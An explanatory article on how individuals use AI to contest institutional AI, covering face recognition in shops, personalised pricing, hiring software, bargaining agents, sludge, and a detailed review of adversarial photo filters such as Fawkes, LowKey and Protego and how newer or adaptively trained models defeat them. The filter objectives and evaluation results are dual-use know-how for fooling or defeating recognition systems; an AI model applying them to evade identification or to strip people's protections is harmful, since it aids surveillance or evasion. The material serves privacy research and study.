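# How individuals use AI to contest the AI of institutions

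## The two sides and what makes them unequal

Institutional AI is any AI system that a company or public body uses to make decisions about people, or to help its staff make them. Retailers use such systems to recognise faces and set prices, employers to sort job applications, and insurers to refuse claims. Individuals have begun to respond with AI tools of their own, which they use to disguise photographs before posting them online, bargain over prices and draft appeals against refusals. Whether such a tool helps depends on how good it is and on the position of the person using it.

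### What institutions do with AI

In September 2025 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's began testing face recognition in two stores. The system, made by Facewatch, alerts staff when someone enters who has been recorded by participating stores for theft, violence or aggression. In *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), Sainsbury's reported 46% less theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour in the trial stores. It says that trained staff review every alert and that the system immediately deletes the image of anyone it does not recognise. Sainsbury's also cites an accuracy of 99.98%, but does not say what this is a percentage of. If it covers every face the cameras scan, the system would make an error for two in every 10,000 visitors. By July 2026 the system was live in 55 stores, and the chain planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Grocery Gazette's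 *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

Price differences are harder to notice, because each shopper sees only one price. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a study in which volunteers filled the same basket at the same moment on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, and sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data. Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Age, race, gender, income and shopping history did not explain who paid more. The software was testing what people would pay, and Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers do not know they are in an experiment. The advocacy group's estimate that this could cost a family of four an extra $1,200 a year holds only if the same family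 keeps getting the high prices. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the programme in December 2025.

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over forty, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Mobley once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., the television station KEYT reported from court documents. The timing suggests that no person read the application, though it does not show which factors the software used. Workday denies that it screens applicants for its customers or that its technology makes hiring decisions. The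 court has set a class-action hearing for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Even a small purchase can be refused. In August 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Matt Arnold, who was waiting at a self-service checkout with a trolley of drinks and snacks, that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier that week. They had the wrong man, but they asked him to leave and told him to contact the facial recognition company Facewatch, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Sainsbury's apologised and blamed human error, and Facewatch told Asian Trader that its technology was not at fault. The store suspended the system. Sainsbury's had advertised human review as a safeguard, but by the company's own account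 that was where the mistake happened.

### Agents and principals

An AI agent is software that can take in a situation, decide on steps and carry them out with little supervision, to pursue a goal given to it by someone, called its principal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use "principal" for whoever deploys the agent, so both a shopper and a shop can be principals. A citizen-side agent is one that acts for an individual in dealings with an institution.

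People delegate to software for the same reasons they hire an estate agent or a lawyer. The agent's time may be cheaper than their own, it may be better at the task, or they may want to hide their identity. As with human agents, the software has to know what the person wants, and some wants are harder to state than others. Shahidi and colleagues compare the seller of a house, who cares mostly about price and speed, with the buyer, who may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours, the layout and much else. The buyer's agent therefore has far more preferences it could get wrong.

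Many citizen-side tools are not agents. A filter that alters a photograph to mislead face recognition acts only once and cannot detect how the recognition system responds. It still belongs with the bargaining agent, because in both cases a person uses software to change what an institution's software concludes, and the outcome depends on what the institution can do in response.

### Three kinds of contest

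Sometimes a person only wants to keep a system from identifying them or building a useful profile of their habits. Success is hard to verify because it means that nothing happens. For example, a shopper isn't told when a camera fails to recognise them.

Bargaining is different because both sides want a deal. Suppose a buyer would pay at most $100 for a used bicycle and the seller would take no less than $60. These are their reservation prices, the worst terms each would accept, and the $40 between them is the surplus. At a price of $70, the buyer keeps $30 of the surplus and the seller gets $10; at $90, the shares are reversed. When an agent bargains for each side, any extra dollar one agent gains for its principal comes out of the other principal's share. If the agents fail to agree, neither principal gets any of the surplus.

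In the remaining kind of contest, the person wants the institution to reconsider a decision it has already made. Arnold's complaint is one example, and an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay is another. In these cases the person usually wants to be identified correctly. Evidence and rules matter more than disguise or price, and a third party such as a court or regulator may make the final decision.

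Five inequalities appear in all of these contests. One side may be able to move last, after seeing what the other has done. One may know more, have the stronger model, or pay less for each case it handles. One may control the setting where the two meet, such as a shop, a website or a complaints procedure. These inequalities need not all favour the same side.

### The advantage of moving last

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the advantage of moving last. A person who does not want to be recognised can choose disguise A or B, and the institution can prepare its system for A or B. The system recognises the person 90 times in 100 if the institution prepares for the right disguise, and 10 times in 100 if it prepares for the wrong one. When neither side can see the other's choice, each does best by choosing at random, and the system recognises the person half the time. If the person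 then gets a better tool that halves the chance of recognition whatever the institution does, the system recognises them a quarter of the time.

| Who chooses last | Recognised, ordinary tool | Recognised, better tool |
|---|---|---|
| The institution, after seeing the disguise | 90 in 100 | 45 in 100 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 50 in 100 | 25 in 100 |
| The person, after seeing the preparation | 10 in 100 | 5 in 100 |

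The system recognises a person 10 times in 100 if they use the ordinary tool and move last, and 45 times in 100 if they use the better tool but move first. The better tool is twice as good as the ordinary one, but it would have to be nine times as good to make up for moving first.

Which side moves last depends largely on speed, with the faster side responding to the slower one. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who adjust to a decision rule, like loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit score. Earlier theory assumed that the institution goes first by fixing a rule, and that people then respond. The paper shows that the order depends on which side updates more often, provided that the two speeds are far enough apart. In its running example, if a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers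 can fit their messages to it. If its operator retrains it every couple of hours while the spammers change their messages once a week, the messages mostly face a filter that has already adjusted to them.

An online platform has the computing power and the constant flow of data to adapt as quickly or slowly as it chooses. Someone who posted an altered photograph three years ago doesn't have that choice, because the recognition system has changed since then and the posted photograph has not.

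Moving first is sometimes better than moving last. In the disguise game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so seeing the other side's choice before moving can never hurt. But many dealings with institutions are less hostile. Zrnic and colleagues found that when the institution uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and people want the best possible score, both sides do better if the people move first. This is probably because gaming a score is a waste of effort if the institution will soon correct for it. They also cite ride-share drivers who logged off together, waited for the shortage to push up fares and then logged back on. The drivers gained by moving first because they could predict how the algorithm would respond. A seller who names a price and convincingly refuses to negotiate also gains from going first.

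### Knowledge and the strength of the model

Sellers usually know more about what they sell than buyers do. Economists call this information asymmetry, and their stock example is a used car with faults that only the seller knows about. The Instacart tests show a newer form of it. The platform had a record of every price it offered, while each shopper saw only one price and had no reason to think there were others. Volunteers in several cities had to coordinate to recover a small part of that record.

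Personal data can widen the gap because a seller can use them to estimate the buyer's reservation price, the most the buyer would pay, which the buyer would rather keep private. In October 2026 the FTC (2026), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered nine companies to explain how they set individual prices and pay. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart among them. The agency had questioned the consultancies that sell pricing tools for an earlier study, but says it learned nothing from them about actual pricing decisions. A single customer, without the FTC's legal powers, has little chance of finding out how a company sets its prices.

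New York requires retailers to display a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, according to Skadden's *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (2026). The notice does not show what other people paid. Maryland went further by restricting the practice itself for grocers and food delivery services from October 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026).

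In theory, the two sides' models could be equally strong or very unequal. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a good agent could in principle serve everyone. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that it could give a person who buys one house in a decade the bargaining power of someone who trades houses every day. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, whoever can pay for more computing has the better agent, and people will pay most where the most is at stake. Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing to level off eventually, but experiments are needed to measure the gap before that point.

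### Sludge and the cost of a case

In 2017 the *Forbes* writer Theo Miller subscribed online to the *New York Times*, and about a month later he decided he did not need it. He could cancel only by phoning customer service, and he never finished doing so. The payments stopped only when someone stole his credit card and he had to cancel it. In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, the economist Page (2026) uses the story to illustrate the subscription trap, a service that is easy to join and hard to leave.

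The trap is one form of sludge. Behavioural economists use this word for friction that stops people from doing what would benefit them, such as a telephone queue before a cancellation or a long form before a claim. Firms often create sludge on purpose.

Sludge is profitable because the company designs the obstacle once, while every customer has to get past it separately. Even an informed, careful customer who values an hour at $30 will sensibly let a wrong charge of $20 stand if disputing it takes an hour. The company keeps $20 from each customer who makes the same calculation. Customers also have limited attention. Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to the sites of 90 software companies, in which at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even one second.

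Competition does not reliably remove the sludge, because switching to a better company also takes effort. Page cites the economist Peter Diamond, who showed that even small search costs can, under some conditions, let firms charge monopoly prices. Firms can also raise search costs by making their contracts hard to compare, as with mobile phone plans and insurance.

AI also makes each case cheaper for the institution. If a refusal costs almost nothing to issue but takes an afternoon to contest, an institution can be wrong fairly often and receive few complaints. A citizen's agent can narrow this gap by waiting in the queue, filling in the form and trying again after a failure. A $20 dispute is worth having if it costs fifty cents, and Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents for tasks they would otherwise never have attempted. But they warn that firms may make prices harder to read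 to offset the agents' skill at comparing them.

### Control of the meeting place

All of this assumes that the platform lets the agent in. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform supplies. A person's own agent can compare several shops and carry their instructions from one to the next, but a platform can slow it down or block it. The platform's agent works smoothly and has access to internal data, but it may steer the customer towards whatever earns the platform most. One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has an interest in which kind of agent people use.

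In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that if the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce also control the agents, customers will likely face more surveillance and find it harder to leave. They want "agent advocates" that answer to the user, which they think will need public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, along with common technical standards and market regulation. Theirs is a position paper, which forecasts these effects rather than measuring them.

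Whoever controls the place also controls where complaints go. When Arnold wanted to clear his name, the shop sent him to Facewatch, which supplied the system he was complaining about.

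## How altered photographs mislead face recognition

A face recognition system can identify someone by matching a picture of them to a photograph they posted online. Clearview AI and PimEyes, whose search engines use a picture of a face to find others of the same person, have collected billions of photographs from the internet (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Protego*, 2025). In response, researchers have developed filters that slightly alter a photograph before its owner posts it, so that the system links it to the wrong person or to nobody.

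### From photograph to match

The operator of a face search engine collects pictures, each with a name or the web page it came from. Software finds the face in each picture. Most systems then align the face (turn and resize it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions) and crop out the rest of the picture. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers called a face embedding. The network is trained so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The stored pictures and their embeddings form the gallery.

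When someone submits a new picture, called the probe, the system puts it through the same steps and compares its embedding with those in the gallery. It reports a match if the similarity to the closest one passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the system mistakes fewer strangers for the people the operator is looking for but misses more of those people. Some operators instead have a person choose from a ranked list of candidates.

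Identification means searching a gallery of pictures to put a name to a face. Verification is the simpler task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks. Many of the tests below measure only one of these tasks.

A filter can affect only the pictures its user controls. For example, altering holiday photographs would not help someone a shop has already recorded for Facewatch.

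### A missed match in two dimensions

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how a match fails. In this invented example, each picture is a point on a map, and the system reports a match if a gallery picture lies within 2 units of the probe. The probe is a street camera's picture of Anna, at (3, 2).

| Picture in the gallery | Position | Distance from the street picture |
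|---|---|---|
| Anna, unaltered | (2, 2) | 1.0 |
| Carla | (3, 5) | 3.0 |
| Anna, altered | (6, 6) | 5.0 |
| Ben | (7, 7) | 6.4 |

If the gallery holds Anna's unaltered profile picture, the system finds it 1 unit from the probe and names her. Suppose instead that she altered the picture before posting it, and the alteration moved its embedding towards Ben's. Her picture is now 5 units from the probe, even though she did nothing to her face in the street. Carla's picture is closer, at 3 units, but that is also outside the threshold, so the system reports no match.

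The same map shows how the protection can fail. If the gallery also holds one unaltered picture of Anna, the system will find that one. If the probe is a picture that Anna altered in the same way, it may also land near (6, 6) and match the altered picture in the gallery. An investigator who looks through the three nearest people, whatever their distance, will still find Anna in second place.

### Fawkes

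In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) present an early filter to counter companies that train recognition models on photographs collected without permission. The filter changes a user's picture so that its embedding is as close to that of someone else's photograph as a limit on visible change allows. They call this alteration a cloak. A company that trains on Anna's cloaked pictures teaches its model to associate her name with the wrong embeddings. A new, unaltered photograph of her has an embedding far from those, so the model gives it another person's name. This is poisoning, because the cloak works by changing what the model learns.

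The paper states the objective as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x \oplus \delta(x, x_T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta(x, x_T)| < \rho$$

Here $x$ is the photograph that the user wants to share and $x_T$ is a photograph of a different person, $T$. The cloak is $\delta(x, x_T)$, and $\oplus$ means adding it to the picture. $\Phi$ is the network that turns a picture into an embedding, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the distance between two embeddings. $|\delta(x, x_T)|$ measures how much the cloak changes what people see, and $\rho$ is the most change allowed. The software looks for the cloak that brings the embedding of the user's picture as close as possible to the other person's without exceeding this limit. The user wants the picture's embedding to end up far from the original one, in any direction, and the other person's photograph makes the search easier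 by giving it a target.

To test Fawkes on commercial services, Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 photographs of one co-author, then tried to identify that person in 32 others. Ordinary cloaks protected every test picture on Microsoft Azure Face, 34% on Amazon Rekognition, and none on Face++, a Chinese service. A stronger version, the robust cloak, protected all of them on all three services. Because the test used only one person's face, it shows that the method could work against real services but gives little evidence of how often it would work for other people.

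The protection also depended on using the filter consistently. The success rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's pictures in the training collection were uncloaked. Most people would struggle to stay below that level, since old photographs remain online and friends and employers post new ones.

### LowKey

Many recognition systems use a network that has already learned to compare faces in general, so the operator can add a person by storing a single picture in a gallery, without training the network on that person. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) presents a filter designed for this kind of system. The filter alters a gallery picture so that its embedding moves away from that of the original, while a penalty for visible differences limits the change.

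LowKey differs from Fawkes mainly in how it computes the change. The user's software cannot inspect Amazon's network, so it computes the change against four open networks at once, since a change that misleads all four may also mislead a fifth. It measures the embedding after finding, aligning and resizing the face, because the recognition network would receive the face in that form. It also uses a blurred copy as well as the sharp one, so that the effect doesn't depend on fine detail that a little smoothing would remove.

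Cherepanova and colleagues call LowKey an evasion tool because it misleads a network that has finished training. It is also partly a poisoning tool, since the face recognition system stores the misleading embedding and compares later probe images with it.

The main test used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 pictures of 530 known people, plus a million pictures of other people as distractors. The researchers chose 100 of the known people at random and altered all of their gallery pictures, then searched with unaltered ones. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the closest picture showed the right person. Rank-50 accuracy counts a search as successful if the right person appeared among the 50 closest pictures, which suits a police department that draws up a list of suspects. The Azure test left out the distractors because that service requires a known identity for every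 picture.

| Gallery pictures | Rekognition, rank-1 | Rekognition, rank-50 | Azure Face, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Saving the altered pictures as compressed JPEG files made little difference. Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy rose from 2.4% to 3.8%.

LowKey worked less well on full-size photographs, the kind people usually post. In a smaller test with ten people, the strongest alteration reduced Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy from 98.5% for unaltered pictures to 32.5%. Azure recognised nobody at that strength. With the weakest alteration, Rekognition still found the right person 94.5% of the time.

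Less visible changes gave people less protection. On the standard FaceScrub pictures, Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy was 2.4% against the full version of LowKey and 17.2% against a fainter version. The full version adds spots and changes the texture of the skin, and Cherepanova and colleagues suspect that nobody can fool the best systems without leaving visible traces. They also warn that LowKey does not always protect people and that a specially built system might get round it.

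### Why the two papers disagree about Fawkes

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes gave complete protection on Rekognition and Azure. Less than a year later, Cherepanova and colleagues called it ineffective in all their experiments, although they had used Shan and colleagues' own code at the highest protection setting. "Ineffective" is a little strong for the rank-1 results, where Fawkes lowered the accuracy of both services by about 16 percentage points, but it is fair for the rank-50 results. On eight open models, accuracy with Fawkes was between 96.5% and 96.7%, almost the same as without it.

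One likely reason is that the tests involved different kinds of system. Shan and colleagues assumed that a company would train a model on each person's pictures, and they say they did not design Fawkes for systems that match pictures by similarity, which Rekognition appears to do. But this cannot explain the result on Azure, which did update its model on the uploaded pictures and still recognised 74.2% of the probes.

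The choice of cloak may account for part of the gap on Rekognition. In the original paper, ordinary cloaks protected only 34% of the test pictures there, not far from the 22.5% that went unrecognised at rank 1 in the later paper. Cherepanova and colleagues don't say whether the code's highest setting produced robust cloaks. On Azure, though, even ordinary cloaks protected 100% of the test pictures in the original paper.

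That leaves the size of the original test, since a result from one co-author's face could easily fail to hold for 100 people chosen at random. Cherepanova and colleagues also criticise the small gallery, but that should have made Fawkes look worse, if anything, because a small gallery contains fewer strangers whose faces might match more closely than the right person's.

Both sets of figures now belong to the history of the subject, since they describe the commercial services of 2020 and early 2021.

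### Filters from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 43 privacy filters and sorts them by what they change. Some, such as Fawkes and LowKey, add faint noise to the pixels. Others make natural-looking changes, such as digital makeup, or change only part of the face or something the person wears. Nearly all run on the user's device before upload, and most target ordinary face recognition.

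Models that handle both pictures and text can work out where someone took a photograph, or what the people in it are doing, without recognising a face. A filter that only hides identity leaves this information in the picture. ReasonBreak and GeoShield, both from 2026, alter pictures to disrupt guesses about location.

Some researchers have given up on faint noise. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that such noise cannot reliably protect a face, and proposes generating a new face that people still recognise but software does not.

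Protego, the filter by Wang and colleagues, deals with the case where both pictures are altered. An intruder may well search with a photograph from the victim's profile that the victim has already protected. With earlier filters, protected pictures of one person tend to land close together, like the two altered pictures of Anna near (6, 6). Protego is therefore designed to scatter them. It also fits the alteration to the angle and expression of the face, so that the alteration looks less odd in video.

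Wang and colleagues put pictures of 20 celebrities in a gallery of about 41,000 pictures. For someone with 50 pictures in the gallery, they measured the share of the 50 closest results that showed that person. The average was 71.68% without protection. Using Protego to protect only the probes or only the gallery pictures cut it to 1.05% or less, while protecting both cut it to 18.09%. When they removed the part of Protego that scatters the pictures, the average with both protected rose to 78.52%, so the filter made people easier to find than no protection did.

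The tests used ten publicly available models, partly because Azure now manually approves face recognition customers and an intruder could get an open model more easily. Protego had access to nine of the models when computing the protection, and the default test used the tenth. On two models outside the group, the share of correct results fell from 98% to 34% for MagFace and from 82% to 20% for FaceNet. These are large reductions, but a search that returns a third of someone's pictures is still enough to identify them.

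FaceCloak needs only one photograph from the user. It generates a small set of synthetic pictures of the same person and uses them to compute one mask that the person can add to any later photograph. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten research models in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*. In identification, the person was not the model's top match for between 80.9% and 88.3% of protected pictures on average, depending on the collection of faces and on the model used to compute the mask. In verification, an average of 82.9% of protected pictures escaped a match, ranging from 65.5% on FaceNet to 97.5% on MobileFace. The next best method, Adv-CPG (2025), generates a whole new portrait and averaged 79.3%. Yahn and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers rather than rerunning them, so small differences between methods mean little.

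### Filters that people would use

*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, but few use such filters regularly, partly because the traces they leave spoil the picture. AuraMask imitates the visible filters that people already choose on Instagram, such as a black-and-white effect, and builds the protection into them rather than trying to hide the alteration.

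Lagogiannis and colleagues made two versions of each filter, one trained to mislead a single model, ArcFace, and the other trained to mislead both ArcFace and a second model, VGGFace2. They then checked how often each model still matched a photograph with its altered copy. This is a hard test for a filter because the two pictures are identical apart from the alteration.

| Filter | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
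|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, highest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| AuraMask black-and-white, one model | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| AuraMask black-and-white, two models | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The version trained on one model fooled that model almost every time but had almost no effect on VGGFace2. The version trained on two models also worked on FaceNet, which neither version had trained on. LowKey's poor scores don't contradict the 2021 results, because the 2021 test compared different photographs of the same person. When Lagogiannis and colleagues did the same, LowKey performed about as well as the two-model filters, and both did better than Fawkes. The AuraMask filters lost much of their effect when both photographs had the same filter.

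The researchers also asked 630 people to judge the results, in two rounds of 315. The black-and-white filter changed the pictures most and scored highest for acceptability among the protective filters. It was the only one to beat both Fawkes and LowKey clearly in both rounds. But the participants rated photographs of strangers and saw only the one-model versions, not the filters that protect more widely.

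### What happens when the system aligns the face

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how the developers of thirteen filters measured their success rates, which often exceed 90%. In the evaluations the three researchers could read, no method published after 2021 aligned the face before testing, although LowKey had done so in 2021. The developers shrank the whole photograph to the size the network accepts, or at best cropped it to the face. A working recognition system aligns the face first, so its network receives a different picture from the one in the test.

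Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same altered pictures through both procedures. They had computed the alterations with a standard method, MI-FGSM, and with an earlier method of their own. The figures give the share of pictures that the models failed to match.

| Method and models | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, four older models | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| MI-FGSM, three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% |
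| Their own method, four older models | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Their own method, three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% |

The older models date from 2016 to 2019, and most developers still test on them. On the newer models, MI-FGSM protected almost nobody once the system aligned the face. Commercial services gave similar results. Two sets of pictures scored 100% and 72% in the whole-photograph test, but 18% and 8% on Amazon's Rekognition. Part of that drop may come from Rekognition's network, which nobody outside Amazon can inspect.

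The thresholds were a second problem. Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four values, which appeared in 2021 and were copied by later researchers without explaining where they came from. These values should accept 1% of strangers as matches, but on whole photographs they accepted between 2.3% and 5.4%. A loose threshold makes any match easier, so it inflates the success rates of filters tested on impersonation, where the altered picture has to match a chosen other person. DiffAM, a makeup filter from 2024, had a published success rate of about 76%. Parlayıcı and colleagues got 31.6% when they ran it, a difference they could not fully explain, and 14.7% after correcting the threshold.

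FaceCloak's 82.9% in verification and Adv-CPG's 79.3% both come from a test in which the filter tried to make each face pass for another person chosen at random. Impersonation is an indirect measure of privacy, because an altered photograph can match that other person and still match its owner.

The thirteen methods include Protego and Adv-CPG but not FaceCloak. Protego's developers cropped a box around the face without aligning it, and Parlayıcı and colleagues did not rerun the developers' tests, so nobody knows how much Protego's figures would change with alignment. They could even improve, since TIP-IM, a 2021 filter whose developers did align the faces, protected 17.8% of pictures in the whole-photograph test and 42.9% when the system aligned them.

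## Why later models can undo the protection

The success rates so far come from tests on models that already existed. A company that copies a photograph today can keep it for decades and search it with newer models. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that filters such as Fawkes and LowKey therefore cannot protect people from large face recognition systems.

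The user alters a picture once, before posting it, and cannot change any copy a company then makes. The user will probably never learn whether the filter worked, because the company keeps its model private. The company can try a new model on its copy whenever one appears, so it moves last, like the institution in the disguise game that prepares after seeing the disguise. To protect the user, the filter has to mislead every model the company will ever use. Ageing helps the user very little. The paper cites evidence that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them reliably at 30.

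### Waiting for a better model

A company can defeat a filter without knowing that anyone uses it, by keeping the pictures it has collected and searching them again when a better model comes out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity pictures that LowKey's developers also used. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they altered all the pictures of that person that the system would store and measured how often it then gave the wrong name to an unaltered picture of them. They then averaged the results.

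The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only the model it was designed to mislead. An April 2021 update raised the error rate of its own target model to 100% and worked on several other established models. But it failed on MagFace, a newer face recognition model, and on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey misled every model designed for face recognition, including MagFace, but the adapted CLIP had an error rate of just 16%, about twice the rate for unprotected people.

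The dates fit the argument less well than the paper suggests. MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes came out before MagFace, but it had already failed on older models. These results show that a filter can fail on a model its developers did not have in mind, even if that model is no newer than the filter.

An experiment with pictures of ordinary objects tests the effect of time more directly. The researchers altered pictures to mislead four leading models of 2015, then gave the same pictures to newer models. On the original four, the alteration cut the share of pictures with the right label among the first five guesses from 93% to 0%. These are the shares for some of the newer models:

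| Model | Year | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 93% | 36% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | 2017 | 95% | 58% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 98% | 79% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 97% | 61% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 97% | 86% |

Nobody had designed the newer models to resist this alteration. The improvement was uneven, but after five years most of the effect had gone.

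### Training on protected pictures

An adaptive opponent, who knows which filter people use, does not have to wait for later models. A filter for the general public has to be easy to get, so a company can get it too, make its own protected pictures, and train a model on them to recognise people despite the alteration.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with WebFace, an older recognition model. Before the extra training, it misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and people who had used one of the filters 55% to 77% of the time. Afterwards, its error rate was 5% to 8% for everyone, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper. The model had not trained on protected pictures of the people in the test, so it had learned to resist the filters themselves. It did equally well on a second collection of pictures, showing 150 celebrities.

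The researchers found that a company can catch the few people who use filters without making most searches less accurate. Its system can use its most accurate model first and turn to the resistant one only when the first finds no confident match. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures then need both models.

They also trained a program to detect protected pictures, using pictures of 25 people, and tested it on pictures of 20 others. It found 99.8% of the protected pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were protected. A detector trained only on Fawkes also found 99.8% of LowKey pictures, but one trained only on LowKey found 43.9% of Fawkes pictures. With such a detector, a company could discard someone's protected pictures and keep any unprotected ones. The paper adds that the police might take an interest in people because they had tried to hide.

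All these tests used tidy sets of celebrity photos, with one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the system's top match, whereas the police may accept a list of 50 candidates.

### Better filters and old pictures

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that users can't counter a company's latest improvement as they could in an arms race, because a better filter protects only the pictures they have not yet posted. The company can ignore the newly protected pictures and search the older ones. In one test, the researchers altered half of a person's pictures with the original Fawkes and half with the update. The update alone had produced an error rate of 100% on its target model, but with the mixture the rate was 6%. People who had started with the first version could not regain their privacy by switching to the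 second.

Even a perfect filter would come too late for most people who had unprotected pictures online before the first filters appeared, because a company could build its gallery from those pictures alone. In the tests, one unprotected picture among the protected ones was enough to break the protection.

The argument is strongest when a company already has the pictures. If someone replaces an old profile picture with a better-protected one, a company that starts collecting afterwards may find only the replacement. A child with no pictures online has no old ones to collect. But in both cases, any new picture must still mislead every later model.

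The paper concludes that people need laws against intrusive face recognition rather than better filters. A commentary in ICLR Blogposts says the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion. The commentary agrees that legislation is the most promising approach, but argues that a temporary technical fix would still be useful because laws are slow and differ between countries.

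### The odds over five models

Suppose that each new model has a 20% chance of defeating a filter, whatever happened with the earlier ones. The filter survives one model with a probability of 0.8. Its chance of surviving five in a row is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or about 33%. A filter that will probably survive any one new model is therefore more likely than not to fail within four.

This calculation assumes that the models are independent, but developers often use similar designs and train on the same data. Suppose each of the five models still has a 20% chance of defeating the filter. If the filter always misleads either all of them or none, its chance of surviving stays at 80%. If each model succeeds exactly where the others fail, the chance falls to zero.

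LowKey's results look more like the first case. It worked against one face recognition model after another, then largely failed against CLIP, which OpenAI had trained differently and for a different purpose. A tool's success against five similar models is therefore little evidence that it will work against a sixth with a new design.

The chance of failure also may not stay fixed at 20%. In the experiment with ordinary objects, later models generally resisted the alteration better, so the chance would rise over time. An adaptive opponent would raise it much faster, and in the tests of Fawkes and LowKey it reached nearly 100%.

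### Faces in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent research concerns software that generates or edits faces, but the few comparisons of older and newer recognition models support the same conclusion. For example, the alterations that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested protected far fewer pictures from newer models than from older ones once the system had aligned the face.

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) tests filters meant to stop an image generator from learning to depict a particular person, scoring how closely the generated face resembles the real one. One filter, PhotoGuard, cut the score from 0.406 to 0.172 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used to compute the protection. On SDXL, a newer generator, the filter did not lower the score, which was 0.662 for unprotected pictures and 0.687 for protected ones.

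Newer models are also better at cleaning the protection off pictures. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested UnGANable, a filter meant to prevent the manipulation of faces. With the filter in place, none of the faces reproduced by the editing software matched the originals. After general-purpose image models had cleaned the pictures, 63% matched with the oldest model and 78% with one of the newest. Plain blurring also reached 63%, which suggests that this filter was weak to begin with. The researchers then tried and failed to design protection that would withstand their cleaning method.

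Some newer filters hold up better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had suggested that adaptive training might not work if each person's filter contained its own secret random element, because a model trained to resist one person's alterations would not necessarily resist another's, but they left the design of such a filter as an open problem. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one, ARFP, which computes the alteration from a key that only the user has. The paper compares ARFP with Fawkes and with Chameleon, a 2024 filter, after three programs had tried to restore the original face. The figures are the shares of pictures that still escaped recognition.

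| Filter | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

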